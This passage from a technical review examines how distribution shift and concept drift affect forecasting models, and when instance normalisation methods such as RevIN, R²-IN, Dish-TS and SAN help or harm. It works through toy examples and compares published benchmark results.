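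Even when the input distribution changes, the change alone does not determine the new mapping. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new P(x) perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption about the shift singles out one new mapping. Covariate shift is such an assumption when the old data cover the new inputs, and label shift is another. The two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same inputs.

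In the property-news example, 45% of all articles contain the word "garden" when articles on dwelling houses and holiday homes are equally common. Suppose this share rises to 54%. Under covariate shift, an article with the word is still about dwelling houses with probability 0.67, and an article without it with probability 0.36, so the best guess for an article without the word is still a holiday home. But label shift also explains the rise if dwelling houses now make up 80% of the incoming articles. The probabilities are then 0.89 and 0.70, and the best guess for every article is a dwelling house. The word is equally common in both cases, and nothing else in the inputs distinguishes them.

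In forecasting, a changed mapping usually soon shows up in the inputs, because each observed value becomes part of the next input window. Suppose a series used to repeat the cycle 10, 12, 14, 12, but the next value is now 14 instead of 10. The next window is then 12, 14, 12, 14, which the old cycle never produced. The new value in that window is effectively a label for the earlier forecast, and it arrives only after the first wrong forecast. A loan model's inputs don't reveal a changed mapping in this way, because one borrower's default does not appear among the next applicant's features.

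### The same limit in the theory of domain adaptation

Research on domain adaptation studies models that learn from one distribution, the source, and then work on another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe each domain by an input distribution and a labelling rule, which gives the probability of class 1 for each input. Write f_S and f_T for the two rules. For any classifier they proved that

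target error ≤ source error + d(S, T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

The term d(S, T) measures how far apart the two input distributions are. The last term is the average disagreement between the old and new rules over either the source inputs or the target inputs, whichever average is smaller.

Making the inputs more alike can reduce only the d(S, T) term. Suppose the task in the toy example is to say whether the next value will be above 12. The old model made no errors and the inputs have not changed, so the first two terms of the bound are zero. The old and new rules disagree on every window, so the last term is 1. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 1, and the actual error is 1 because the old model is now wrong every time.

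Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected the disagreement to be small in practice and concentrated on the distance between the inputs, which can be estimated without labels. A second version of their bound replaces the disagreement with λ, the combined error on both domains of the best single classifier from the chosen class. When λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains. The counterpart of λ for squared error is the sum of the best compromise's errors on the two domains. In the example, this is 4 + 4 = 8, twice the lower bound of 4.

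An upper bound can be loose, so a large last term does not prove that adaptation must fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which no learner can do well on every possible target. The old inputs lie at odd multiples of a small step, all in class 0, and the new inputs lie at even multiples. The two sets interleave, so a simple classifier can hardly tell them apart. The new points could all be in class 0 or all be in class 1. A learner with labelled old points and unlabelled new ones receives the same data in both cases, so its errors on the two targets add up to 1, and at least one of them is a half or more.

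Both targets satisfy the covariate-shift assumption because the new points have no old labels to contradict. So even when the inputs are nearly identical and the mapping counts as unchanged, the learner has no guarantee of accurate predictions. It also needs a reason to believe that neighbouring points have similar labels.

Making the inputs alike can even put the two domains in conflict. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that transform inputs until both domains have the same input distribution. In its counterexample, the old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −0.5. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1.5. One rule, "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is correct for both.

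Adding 1 to the old inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the old class 1 now lies above 0.5 and the new class 1 below it. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so every classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 1. Subtracting each domain's own mean gives the same result, shifted by a constant. Centring therefore reverses the mapping between the domains, even though it was the same in both for the original inputs.

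A forecaster with instance normalisation can have the same problem. Suppose the window 10, 12, 14, 12 is still followed by 10, while 110, 112, 114, 112 is followed by 114. A model trained on the raw values can learn both patterns, but normalisation makes the two windows identical, so the best a forecaster that uses it can do is forecast each window's mean.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors:

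source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

d_Y is the distance between the class proportions in the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between the distributions of the transformed inputs. Both use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z, even if each domain has its own transformation. In the toy example, the outcome was always "not above 12" and is now always "above 12", so d_Y is 1. The windows are identical, so d_Z is 0. By the bound, the combined error must be at least 0.5, and the true minimum is 1.

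The bound reflects a changed mapping only through its effect on the overall proportions of the outputs. In the counterexample, half the points are in class 1 in both domains, so d_Y and the bound are both 0, although the errors add up to 1. The paper points out this gap. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) summarises the result by saying that when the class proportions differ, better feature alignment means a worse joint error. Strictly, better alignment raises the minimum possible joint error, and a poor model's error may already be far above that minimum.

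Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues looked for the effect in three datasets of handwritten and street-sign-style digits, which had different proportions of each digit. They trained a network to classify the source digits while making its features indistinguishable between source and target. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but long training of this kind could also hurt target accuracy for other reasons, which the experiment does not rule out.

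All these results compare the old and new rules at the same inputs, which is awkward when the inputs do not overlap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the disagreement term is then undefined, because the old data contain no information about the old rule at the new inputs. For a town whose old mornings never reached 70 megawatts, the data cannot show how the mapping has changed at 70. They propose pairing old inputs with nearby new ones, by moving one distribution onto the other with as little total movement as possible, and comparing the outputs within each pair. Their error bound then covers regression as well as classification, and one can estimate both kinds of shift from labelled samples.

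A drawback of the new measure is that it can be large when the mapping has not changed. In the growing town, suppose mornings were spread evenly between 40 and 60 megawatts and are now spread evenly between 60 and 80, while afternoons are still 1.2 times mornings. Each old morning is paired with a new one that is 20 megawatts higher on average, so the afternoons differ by 24 megawatts on average, and the measure gives a concept shift of 24. This is sensible in an error bound, because the old data could not guarantee that the rule held above 60 megawatts, but it would mislead anyone using it to decide whether the rule had changed.

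### A changed mapping that normalisation does repair

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, write that normalisation strategies are ineffective against concept drift, meaning a change in the relationship from x to y. As a rule of thumb this is sound, but it has an apparent exception. Consider a series that moves halfway back towards some level c at each step:

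x(t+1) = c + 0.5·(x(t) − c) + noise

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and c jumps from 0 to 5. Before the jump, a reading of 3 led to 1.5 on average, and now it leads to 4. The best one-step forecast has changed from 0.5x to 0.5x + 2.5, so the mapping from the current reading to the next is different at every x. A frozen model that still forecasts 0.5x adds 2.5², or 6.25, to the noise variance of 1 in its expected squared error.

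An instance-normalised linear model can centre the reading on the mean m of a recent window and forecast m + 0.5·(x(t) − m). This differs from the best forecast by 0.5·(m − c), so the excess error is a quarter of the average of (m − c)². With a window of 24 values, all from after the jump, that is about 0.04. The repair is almost complete, even though the model keeps its old coefficient of 0.5 and no other parameter has changed.

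The lower bound still holds, because the centred model has a different input. For a model that receives only the current reading, the same input can occur in both periods and lead to different outcomes. A window of 24 readings has a mean of about 0, give or take 0.4, in the old period and about 5 in the new one. Practically no window occurs in both periods, so one function of the window can be right in both. The level c corresponds to the hidden factor z in the formula that showed how solar capacity alters the mapping from morning to afternoon. The 24 readings nearly determine c, so the same event is concept drift for the one-reading model and covariate shift for the 24-reading model.

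The repair is gradual. When half the window still dates from before the jump, m is about 2.5 and the excess error is about 1.6. A shorter window catches up sooner but gives a noisier mean. With 4 values, the excess error is about 0.17 even long after the jump. Economists face the same trade-off with intercept corrections, which adjust the constant term of a forecasting equation after a break. Clements and Hendry (1996) showed that these corrections can improve forecasts, though they may reduce the bias only by increasing the variance of the errors.

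If c stays fixed but the coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.5, a reading above c tends to be followed by one below it. The series has the same mean as before and the same variance, 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, so centring and rescaling use the same statistics as before and correct nothing. The old forecast is off by x(t) − c, which gives an excess error of 1.33. Forecasting c would give a quarter of that, 0.33, which is the best that any fixed function of the current reading can do over the two periods. The frozen model is now worse than a forecast of the recent average.

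The current reading alone does not reveal the change, since its distribution is the same as before. A longer window does, because successive readings used to stay on the same side of the mean and now tend to alternate. Normalisation preserves this pattern, but a backbone trained only on the old kind of series is unlikely to have learned to use it. A backbone trained on many series, some persistent and some alternating, could learn to estimate the coefficient from the window. For that backbone the reversal would be a covariate shift, which it could handle because of its training data and longer input, not because of normalisation.

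The two kinds of change often occur together. Economists usually write the process as x(t+1) = k + φ·x(t) + noise, which settles around the level k/(1 − φ). Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, note that this level can move because the intercept k changes or because the dynamics change while the data have a non-zero mean. If k is 2.5 and φ goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the level falls from 5 to 1.67. A frozen model with the old k and φ has an excess error of 4.11. Centring by an accurate recent mean reduces this to 1.33, the part due to the reversed coefficient. According to an explainer on the Economics Observatory website, shifts in the long-run mean and changes in long-run trends are the main sources of systematic forecast failure, so the part that centring removes matters a good deal in practice.

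So normalisation absorbs a change in the mapping when the whole process, outputs included, has moved or stretched as one. In terms of the best one-step forecasts, the condition for some positive a and some b is

f₁(x) = a · f₀((x − b)/a) + b

The jump in c meets the condition on the forecasts with a = 1 and b = 5. The reversed coefficient cannot meet it, because shifting and stretching a straight line in this way leaves its slope at 0.5. Even when the condition is met, it must also be possible to estimate a and b from the window's mean and standard deviation, so the window must be long enough to give usable estimates and recent enough to lie after the change.

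The solar panels fail this test because they reduce only the afternoon load. On the first day with panels, the window of yesterday morning, yesterday afternoon and this morning still reads 50, 60, 50, but the afternoon load is 35 instead of 60. No function of that window can predict the afternoon correctly both before and after the panels are installed. On the second day the window reads 50, 35, 50. A forecaster that repeats yesterday's afternoon now correctly predicts 35, with or without normalisation, but one that multiplies this morning's reading by 1.2 is still wrong on the hundredth day.

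Adding other series to the input is a more deliberate way of doing the same thing. ShifTS, the method by Zhao, Liu and Prakash, uses RevIN to handle changes of level and scale and attributes the remaining shift to missing information. It assumes that the target depends on outside variables during the horizon as well as the look-back window, as when a cold spell or a heat wave sets off an outbreak of flu-like illness. A model that conditions on those variables in both periods should face a more stable mapping. Their future values are unknown at forecast time, so ShifTS first predicts a summary of the parts whose relationship with the target stayed stable in training, and then forecasts from that summary. If the relationship between the weather and the illness also changes, the lower bound applies to the larger input too.

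## When does normalisation harm a forecast although the mapping has not changed?

Normalisation can make forecasts worse even when the mapping stays the same. It turns windows that differ only in level and scale into the same input, so the backbone produces the same output for all of them, even when different outcomes follow, as in the room with a thermostat.

### What RevIN assumes about the mapping

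Let x′ = (x − μₓ)/σₓ be the normalised window and y′ = (y − μₓ)/σₓ the horizon, normalised with the window's own statistics. Berthelier and colleagues give the exact factorisation of the mapping as

p(y|x) = p(y|y′, x) · p(y′|x′, x) · p(x′|x)

From right to left, the factors describe normalising the window, forecasting in normalised space and returning to the original units. The window fully determines x′, so p(x′|x) involves no uncertainty. RevIN simplifies the other two factors:

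- p(y′|x′, x) becomes p(y′|x′), so the normalised horizon depends only on the window's shape.
- p(y|y′, x) becomes p(y|y′, μₓ, σₓ), so the return to original units needs only the window's mean and standard deviation.

Simplifying p(y|y′, x) introduces no error here, because y = σₓy′ + μₓ by definition. Replacing p(y′|x′, x) with p(y′|x′) can introduce error, because x contains the level and scale and x′ does not. This replacement is exact only if ay + b follows ax + b with the same probability as y follows x. RevIN fully repairs a location-scale change under the same condition.

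### A full car park

Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a signal that levels off at a maximum. Suppose a car park with 100 spaces gains ten cars an hour until it is full. After hourly counts of 10, 20 and 30, the next count is 40. After 80, 90 and 100, the next count is 100. In both cases the next count is the last count plus ten, up to a maximum of 100, so the mapping has not changed.

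The two windows have means of 20 and 90 and the same standard deviation, 8.16, so both normalise to −1.22, 0, 1.22. The next value normalises to (40 − 20)/8.16 = 2.45 in the first case and (100 − 90)/8.16 = 1.22 in the second. A model fitted only to windows like the first outputs 2.45 for both. For the fuller car park, this denormalises to 90 + 2.45 × 8.16 = 110, ten more cars than there are spaces.

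Training on both kinds of window does not solve the problem. If they are equally common, the best single output is 1.84, which gives forecasts of 35 and 105, each with a squared error of 25. That error is a quarter of the squared gap between the two answers, as in the lower bound for a changed mapping. Capping the forecasts at 100 would help here, but only because the limit is known.

A model without instance normalisation could learn the rule exactly, but only if its training data included nearly full car parks and it could represent a curve. A straight line fitted to mornings with 10 to 40 cars also forecasts 110 after a count of 100. Normalisation harms a forecast when the training data show how the level affects the outcome and the backbone could have learned that effect.

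### How covariate shift becomes concept drift

The mapping in normalised space is an average over all the levels and scales that a given shape can have:

p(y′|x′) = Σ p(y′|x′, μ, σ) · p(μ, σ|x′), summed over the possible values of μ and σ.

This formula has the same form as the one for the town's solar capacity, with the level and scale as the hidden factor. If typical levels change, p(μ, σ|x′) changes, so p(y′|x′) can change even though p(y|x) has not. A covariate shift in the original units then becomes concept drift for the backbone.

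Suppose 90% of the rising windows in the training year came from the emptier car park and 10% from the fuller one. The best output in normalised space is 0.9 × 2.45 + 0.1 × 1.22 = 2.33, which gives forecasts of 39 and 109 and an MSE of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. Then a new office opens nearby and the proportions reverse. A frozen model makes the same forecasts, but its MSE rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 81 = 73. Refitting the backbone would lower the best output to 1.35 and bring the MSE back to 9. A flexible model that had learned both cases from the raw counts would have had no error in either year.

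An alarm based on the raw counts would detect the change at once, but one based on the normalised inputs would not go off, because after normalisation these windows are −1.22, 0, 1.22 in both years.

This complicates the reasoning behind ShifTS, which applies RevIN before it deals with concept drift. Zhao and colleagues call removing shifts in level and scale a prerequisite, because a stable conditional distribution is hard to learn while the marginal distributions are changing. That order suits the growing town, where high windows behave like low ones, but in the car park, standardising the marginals makes the conditional distribution unstable.

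### Over-stationarisation

Instance normalisation makes a series more stationary, meaning that its statistics vary less over time. The 2022 paper on the Non-stationary Transformer, a forecasting model, calls it over-stationarisation when this removes information that would have helped the forecast. The term applies whether or not anything has shifted since training. In a transformer, attention weights control how much each part of the window contributes to the forecast. When the model computes them from normalised values, windows with the same shape get the same weights, so the emptier and the fuller car park do too.

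Denormalisation restores the level, but only after the backbone has finished. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) points out that this step uses only the mean and variance and has no learnable parameters, so it cannot reproduce how the original level affected the outcome. For example, one bus may be 2, 3 and 4 minutes late at successive stops, and another 20, 30 and 40 minutes late. The backbone receives the same input for both, though a dispatcher is likely to intervene only in the second case.

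How much this matters varies a good deal between real datasets. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, trained simple forecasters with and without RevIN on nine globally standardised datasets, with a look-back window of 96 values. Averaged over four horizons, RevIN cut the MSE from 0.480 to 0.377 on one of the ETT datasets and from 0.520 to 0.474 on Traffic. It raised the MSE from 0.227 to 0.256 on Solar and from 0.298 to 0.355 on daily exchange rates. On exchange rates, removing only part of the level and scale gave an MSE of 0.246, better than with full RevIN or none, which suggests that the level there carries useful information. These results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences on other datasets mean little.

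The loss on Solar may be partly due to the short window. The readings are ten minutes apart, so 96 of them cover 16 hours, and a window's mean depends on how much of the night it includes. This fits *CycleNet*, which attributes the loss to the night-time zeros. Instance normalisation helped on Solar in the ablation by Berthelier and colleagues, but their shortest window had 168 values, which cover more than a day even at ten-minute intervals.

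Time-series foundation models, at the other extreme, train on many unrelated datasets and then forecast new ones without further training. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) tested four such architectures. Normalising by the mean and standard deviation cut the scaled mean absolute error by 89% compared with raw inputs, and by 44% compared with other normalisation methods. Over-stationarisation must occur here too, but losing the original scale probably does these models little harm, because a value of 80 has no common meaning across electricity, weather and retail sales.

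### When the window's statistics are themselves distorted

Normalisation can also harm a forecast when the window's statistics describe it badly. Suppose a window should read 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, but a fault records the last value as 116. The mean rises from 12 to 32 and the standard deviation from 2.8 to 42. The four correct values become −0.57, −0.52, −0.48 and −0.43, so their upward trend almost disappears. Denormalisation then multiplies any error in the backbone's output by 42 instead of 2.8.

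The median, which is the middle value, stays at 12. So does the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median, which is 2 with or without the fault. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable with the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Fu and Yang built a version of RevIN from these two statistics and called it R²-IN. They used DLinear as the backbone, with a look-back window of 336 values and horizons from 96 to 720. They profiled 11 datasets but published forecast errors for only three of them:

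| Dataset | Horizon | MSE without instance normalisation | MSE with RevIN | MSE with R²-IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 13.28 | 104.02 | 12.92 |
| Electricity | 192 | 15.67 | 92.08 | 15.24 |
| Electricity | 336 | 22.32 | 56.59 | 18.00 |
| Electricity | 720 | 24.97 | 36.77 | 24.91 |
| Exchange | 96 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Exchange | 192 | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Exchange | 336 | 0.202 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
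| Exchange | 720 | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| ETTh2 | 192 | 0.204 | 0.153 | 0.162 |
| ETTh2 | 336 | 0.168 | 0.173 | 0.171 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |

On Electricity at 96 steps, RevIN raised the MSE from 13.3 to 104.0, a 683% increase, while the mean absolute error roughly doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78. This happens when a few errors are very large. For example, one error of 1,000 among 10,000 forecasts adds 100 to the MSE but only 0.1 to the mean absolute error. RevIN's MSE also falls as the horizon grows, although forecasting further ahead is normally harder. This too suggests that a small number of windows account for most of the MSE.

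R²-IN avoided the failure on Electricity, but it improved on no instance normalisation by only about 3% at 96 and 192 steps, and by almost nothing at 720. On Exchange it did nearly as badly as RevIN, so outliers cannot explain that result. Losing the level is a better candidate, because the harm grows with the horizon, as it would if rates far from their usual level slowly returned to it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the Exchange test set used by Yu and colleagues has 1,422 daily examples, enough for only about two non-overlapping 720-day horizons.

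Fu and Yang also tried a corrected version, R²-IN+, which replaces the constant 1.4826 with each window's own ratio of standard deviation to MAD. Multiplying the MAD by this ratio gives the standard deviation, so when R²-IN+ restores the forecast's level and scale, it differs from RevIN only in using the median instead of the mean. On Electricity its MSE at 96 steps was 12.97, about the same as R²-IN's. This suggests that RevIN's failure there came from the mean rather than the standard deviation. The result also fits the algebra of linear forecasters, in which the standard deviation affects only the constant term.

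### A rule that chose the wrong normaliser

Fu and Yang then tested whether a simple diagnosis of each dataset could identify the right method. They used a standard algorithm to search the look-back windows for change points, where a series' behaviour shifts abruptly. They scored each dataset by the frequency of change points in the last quarter of the window. The rule selected R²-IN+ if the score was below 0.5 and RevIN otherwise. The theory behind choosing RevIN was that a recent spike may mark the start of a new regime, in which case a mean that reacts to the spike will be closer to future values.

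Electricity had the highest possible score, 1.0, so the rule selected RevIN. The resulting MSE at 96 steps was 127.7 in one results table and 195.0 in another. Across all tests, the rule had the worst average rank of the five methods, 4.17, and plain R²-IN had the best, 2.08.

To show that the rule was at fault and not the idea of choosing, Fu and Yang reversed it and reran the 96-step test on a random subset of Electricity. The reversed rule selected R²-IN+ and got an MSE of 47.5, against 53.9 for R²-IN, 56.7 for RevIN and 60.3 for the original rule. This does not support their conclusion that a well-designed adaptive rule can beat the best fixed method, because a rule makes only one choice per dataset, so the reversed rule is the same method as R²-IN+ here. The original rule is likewise the same as RevIN, yet their scores differed on the subset, and on the full test set the rule scored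 127.7 or 195.0 against RevIN's 104.0. If the same method can vary this much, a gap between 47.5 and 53.9 means little. RevIN was also only 5% worse than R²-IN on the subset but eight times worse on the full data, so most of the failure must come from windows that the subset left out.

The guide's final advice is to use a median-based method if the average k exceeds 1,000 or the change-point score is at least 0.75, and otherwise to test both kinds. This rule selects a median-based method for Exchange, although plain DLinear was much better on that dataset at long horizons. The guide does not include the option of omitting instance normalisation.

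### Why Electricity gives opposite results

In the ablation by Berthelier and colleagues, instance normalisation greatly reduced the error on Electricity. Fu and Yang found that it increased the error eightfold on data from the same source, and Yu and colleagues found no difference. The table lists these results, but the units differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The figures from Berthelier and colleagues are losses in data units.

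| Study | Backbone | Test users | Look-back–horizon | MSE with global standardisation only | MSE with instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berthelier and colleagues | PatchTST | new | 504–168 | 21.33 | 1.02 |
| Berthelier and colleagues | DLinear | new | 504–168 | 10.67 | 1.29 |
| Berthelier and colleagues | DLinear | same as in training | 168–24 | 78.28 | 45.01 |
| Berthelier and colleagues | DLinear | same as in training | 504–168 | 15.72 | 16.04 |
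| Yu and colleagues | simple network | same as in training | 96–(96 to 720) | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| Fu and Yang | DLinear | same as in training | 336–96 | 13.28 | 104.02 |

The choice of test users explains much of the difference. DLinear's gain on new users disappears when the test users come from the training set and the window is long, which agrees with the result of Yu and colleagues. The backbone matters less, since DLinear also gains a lot on new users, but it can still matter for other architectures. In the *ProbTS* benchmark, a probabilistic model called CSDI did worse on Electricity with RevIN than with a simpler rescaling.

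But neither the split nor the backbone can turn a small difference into an eightfold increase. The most likely reason for the increase is the data preparation. The original source, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (2015), contains 370 clients. Some became clients only after 2011, and their earlier consumption is recorded as zero. Berthelier and colleagues discarded constant windows and removed clients with too many missing values. Yu and colleagues used a version with only 321 clients. Fu and Yang cite the original source and describe no such cleaning.

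Their own diagnostics suggest that the constant stretches were still there. The average k on Electricity was 522 million, whereas normally distributed data give about 1.48. They attribute this to extreme outliers, and *NoRIN* (2026), a paper on a later normalisation method, repeats that interpretation when it cites the result as evidence about heavy-tailed data. However, no plausible electricity reading is far enough from the rest to produce such a ratio. A MAD of zero easily would, and the MAD is zero whenever more than half of a window's values are identical. Electricity is also the only dataset without a valid figure for skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is undefined when a window has no variance.

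*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), which introduced DLinear, reports an MSE of 0.153 for the model on Electricity at 192 steps. Fu and Yang's MSE for this baseline was 15.67, although the mean absolute errors were much closer, at 0.249 and 0.428 respectively. Fu and Yang's test data must therefore contain a few extreme values even before RevIN is applied. One possible source is a client whose load was zero for most of the training period. Its training standard deviation would be small, so global standardisation would make ordinary later readings enormous.

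The loss may have made the result worse. A loss computed after denormalisation gives more weight to large-scale windows, so if Fu and Yang computed it on the denormalised forecasts, as the original RevIN does, a few extreme windows would have dominated the training as well as the test score. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) argues that forecasting papers should state where they compute the loss because of this weighting. Berthelier and colleagues found that moving the loss to normalised space roughly halved DLinear's Electricity error for users in the training set in two of the four settings they tested. Repeating Fu and Yang's experiment without the constant windows would show how much of the 104.0 came from the data and how much from RevIN.

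## What do the later normalisation methods add?

RevIN reuses the input window's mean and standard deviation for the forecast horizon, removes both from the backbone's input, assumes that only they shift, and applies a single pair to the whole window. Later methods relax one or more of these assumptions. They still normalise, forecast and then denormalise, and most of them work with any backbone.

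### A horizon with its own level and scale

Suppose a series rises by 1 at each step. The window 10, 11, 12, 13 has a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and the horizon 14, 15 has a mean of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalisation with the window's statistics, the horizon has mean δ = 3/1.12 = 2.68 and standard deviation λ = 0.5/1.12 = 0.45. A steeper line gives the same δ and λ because the slope cancels, and a falling line gives δ = −2.68. RevIN's backbone has to learn these numbers because the affine layer cannot.

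Berthelier and colleagues tried putting them into the output layer, which is then no longer the exact inverse of the input layer. They call the method cmIN:

x̃ = γ(x − μₓ)/σₓ + ν

ŷ = σₓ · (α · (f(x̃) − ν)/γ + β) + μₓ

Here α stands in for λ and β for δ, and each group of users has its own values. The test data were synthetic sine waves, some on a rising trend and others on a falling one, so δ and λ were constant within each group. When α and β started from the averages of λ and δ in the training data, cmIN cut the MSE in normalised space by 15.2% on average. Without this initialisation, the reduction was only 0.33%. Gradient descent therefore failed to find values that could be computed as simple averages, even though the shift was constant within each group.

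cmIN did not work on real datasets. The value of δ for a single user kept changing over time, so no constant could represent it.

A shift that varies has to be predicted from the window, and Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *Dish-TS* (2023), do this with two small networks. Each network turns the window into a level φ and a scale ξ. One pair (subscript b) describes the window and the other (subscript h) describes the horizon:

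ŷ = ξ_h · f((x − φ_b)/ξ_b) + φ_h

In the simple version tested, φ is a weighted sum of the window's values, passed through a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The scale ξ is the square root of the average squared difference between the window's values and φ. Training also penalises the squared gap between φ_h and the horizon's true mean, because the forecast error alone gives the horizon network too little guidance.

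This design has a side effect on the scale. By the usual decomposition of a squared distance,

ξ_h² = σₓ² + (μₓ − φ_h)²

so the horizon's scale can never be smaller than the window's standard deviation, and it grows whenever the method expects the level to move. For the window 10, 12, 14, 12 and a predicted level of 15, ξ_h is √(2 + 9) = 3.3. If the series is going to fluctuate as before, the backbone has to cancel the extra scale.

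Dish-TS also lacks the location-scale property, because the weights in φ need not sum to 1. Suppose the four weights are 0.225 each, for a sum of 0.9. The window 10, 12, 14, 12 then has φ_b = 10.8 and becomes −0.43, 0.65, 1.73, 0.65. If every value then rises by 100, φ_b is 100.8 and the window becomes 0.81, 0.99, 1.17, 0.99. The cycle is now much flatter, whereas RevIN would have given the backbone the same input before and after the rise.

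Fan, Wang and colleagues report that Dish-TS lowered the error of existing models by 28.6% on average when forecasting one variable and by 21.9% when forecasting several. The gains depended heavily on the model it was added to. In 24-step forecasts on electricity data, the MSE fell from 4.394 to 1.116 for Informer, but only from 1.259 to 1.205 for N-BEATS.

Over a long horizon, even one predicted mean may be too coarse. Liu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (2023), cut both window and horizon into slices of equal length. Their method, SAN, normalises each slice of the window by its own mean and standard deviation. A small network then predicts the statistics of every future slice:

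μ̂ = w₁ · MLP(slice means − ρ, normalised series) + w₂ · ρ

σ̂ = MLP(slice standard deviations, normalised series)

MLP is a two-layer network, ρ is the mean of the whole window, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights that start at 1. The network therefore predicts how far each future slice will lie from the window's mean, which is easier than predicting the slice's level directly. SAN then multiplies each slice of the backbone's output by its σ̂ and adds its μ̂. Training first fits the statistics network to the true statistics of the horizon, then freezes it while the backbone learns to forecast the normalised values.

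Splitting the window into slices can help a forecaster adapt sooner after a change of level. In the series that moves halfway back towards a level c, a jump in c from 0 to 5 left an excess error of about 1.6 when half of a 24-value window dated from before the jump. If that window is split into two slices of 12, the later slice lies wholly after the jump, and a forecaster that centres on its mean has an excess error of about 0.07. When the level is stable, the shorter average gives a slightly larger excess error than the full window (0.07 against 0.04). SAN can learn from the training data how much weight to give the recent slices.

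Liu and colleagues report large gains for SAN with four backbones on nine datasets, but *NoRIN* later found almost no gain over RevIN across 90 settings (six backbones, five datasets and three horizons). SAN's MSE was 0.013 lower than RevIN's on average, and nearly all of this difference came from one setting in which RevIN's results varied widely across three runs (mean 2.27, standard deviation 1.93). Without that setting, the average difference is about 0.001.

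### Letting the backbone see the level

Dish-TS and SAN change the processing after the backbone. Other methods address over-stationarisation by giving the backbone some of the level and scale information that normalisation removed.

The Non-stationary Transformer does this in the attention step. An attention layer gives a score to each pair of positions i and j in the window, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 over j. In the simplest case the score is the product of the two values. Writing x = σz + μ, where z is the normalised value,

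xᵢxⱼ = σ²zᵢzⱼ + σμzⱼ + σμzᵢ + μ²

Softmax ignores any term that is the same for every j, so the last two terms drop out. Attention on normalised values uses only zᵢzⱼ, so it loses the multiplier σ² and the offset σμzⱼ. The model still normalises its input, but it learns a multiplier and an offset from the window's statistics and applies them to the attention scores. The two car parks with counts of 10, 20, 30 and 80, 90, 100 have the same σ², but σμzⱼ is 4.5 times as large for the fuller one. Their attention weights and forecasts can therefore differ.

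This remedy needs a backbone with attention layers. Berthelier and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a way to reintroduce the statistics inside an arbitrary architecture.

A cruder method works with any backbone. Yu and colleagues leave some of the level and scale in the input, by an amount that a fixed number α controls:

x̃ = (x − αμₓ) / σₓ^α

ŷ = σₓ^α · f(x̃) + αμₓ

With α = 1, this α-RevIN is ordinary instance normalisation with denormalisation, and with α = 0 it does nothing. With α = 0.99, the emptier car park's window becomes −1.23, 0.03, 1.28 and the fuller one's becomes −1.14, 0.11, 1.36. The two inputs now differ, but only by about 0.09, while the correct outputs differ by 1.16, so the backbone would have to learn a very steep function.

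A smaller α makes the level easier for the backbone to detect, but it also passes on more of any shift. If the cycle 10, 12, 14, 12 jumps by 100, the backbone's input moves by 0.7 when α is 0.99, compared with 0 under RevIN and 71 under global standardisation. The best α therefore depends on how informative the level is and how far it is likely to move after deployment. Only the first can be estimated from the training period.

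Removing most of the local statistics generally helped on Electricity, Traffic, Weather and two of the ETT datasets. Partial removal worked better on exchange rates, but Yu and colleagues used α = 0.99 for every dataset in their main experiments, which gave an exchange-rate MSE of 0.315 instead of 0.246. A partial method adds a setting to tune, and using one value for every dataset loses much of the benefit.

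### Beyond the mean and the standard deviation

When the cycle 10, 12, 14, 12 speeds up to 10, 14, 10, 14, the backbone receives an unfamiliar input under RevIN. FAN, a method from 2024, works on the frequencies of the window instead. It extracts the strongest cycles, uses the backbone to forecast the remainder, and extends the extracted cycles separately. Both windows here consist of a constant and one pure cycle, so nothing remains after extraction, and the backbone's input no longer depends on the speed. The part of FAN that extends the cycles must now handle the change in speed, and the new cycle length may never have occurred in training. Berthelier and colleagues call this direction promising because it covers a wider range of shifts than changes of level and scale.

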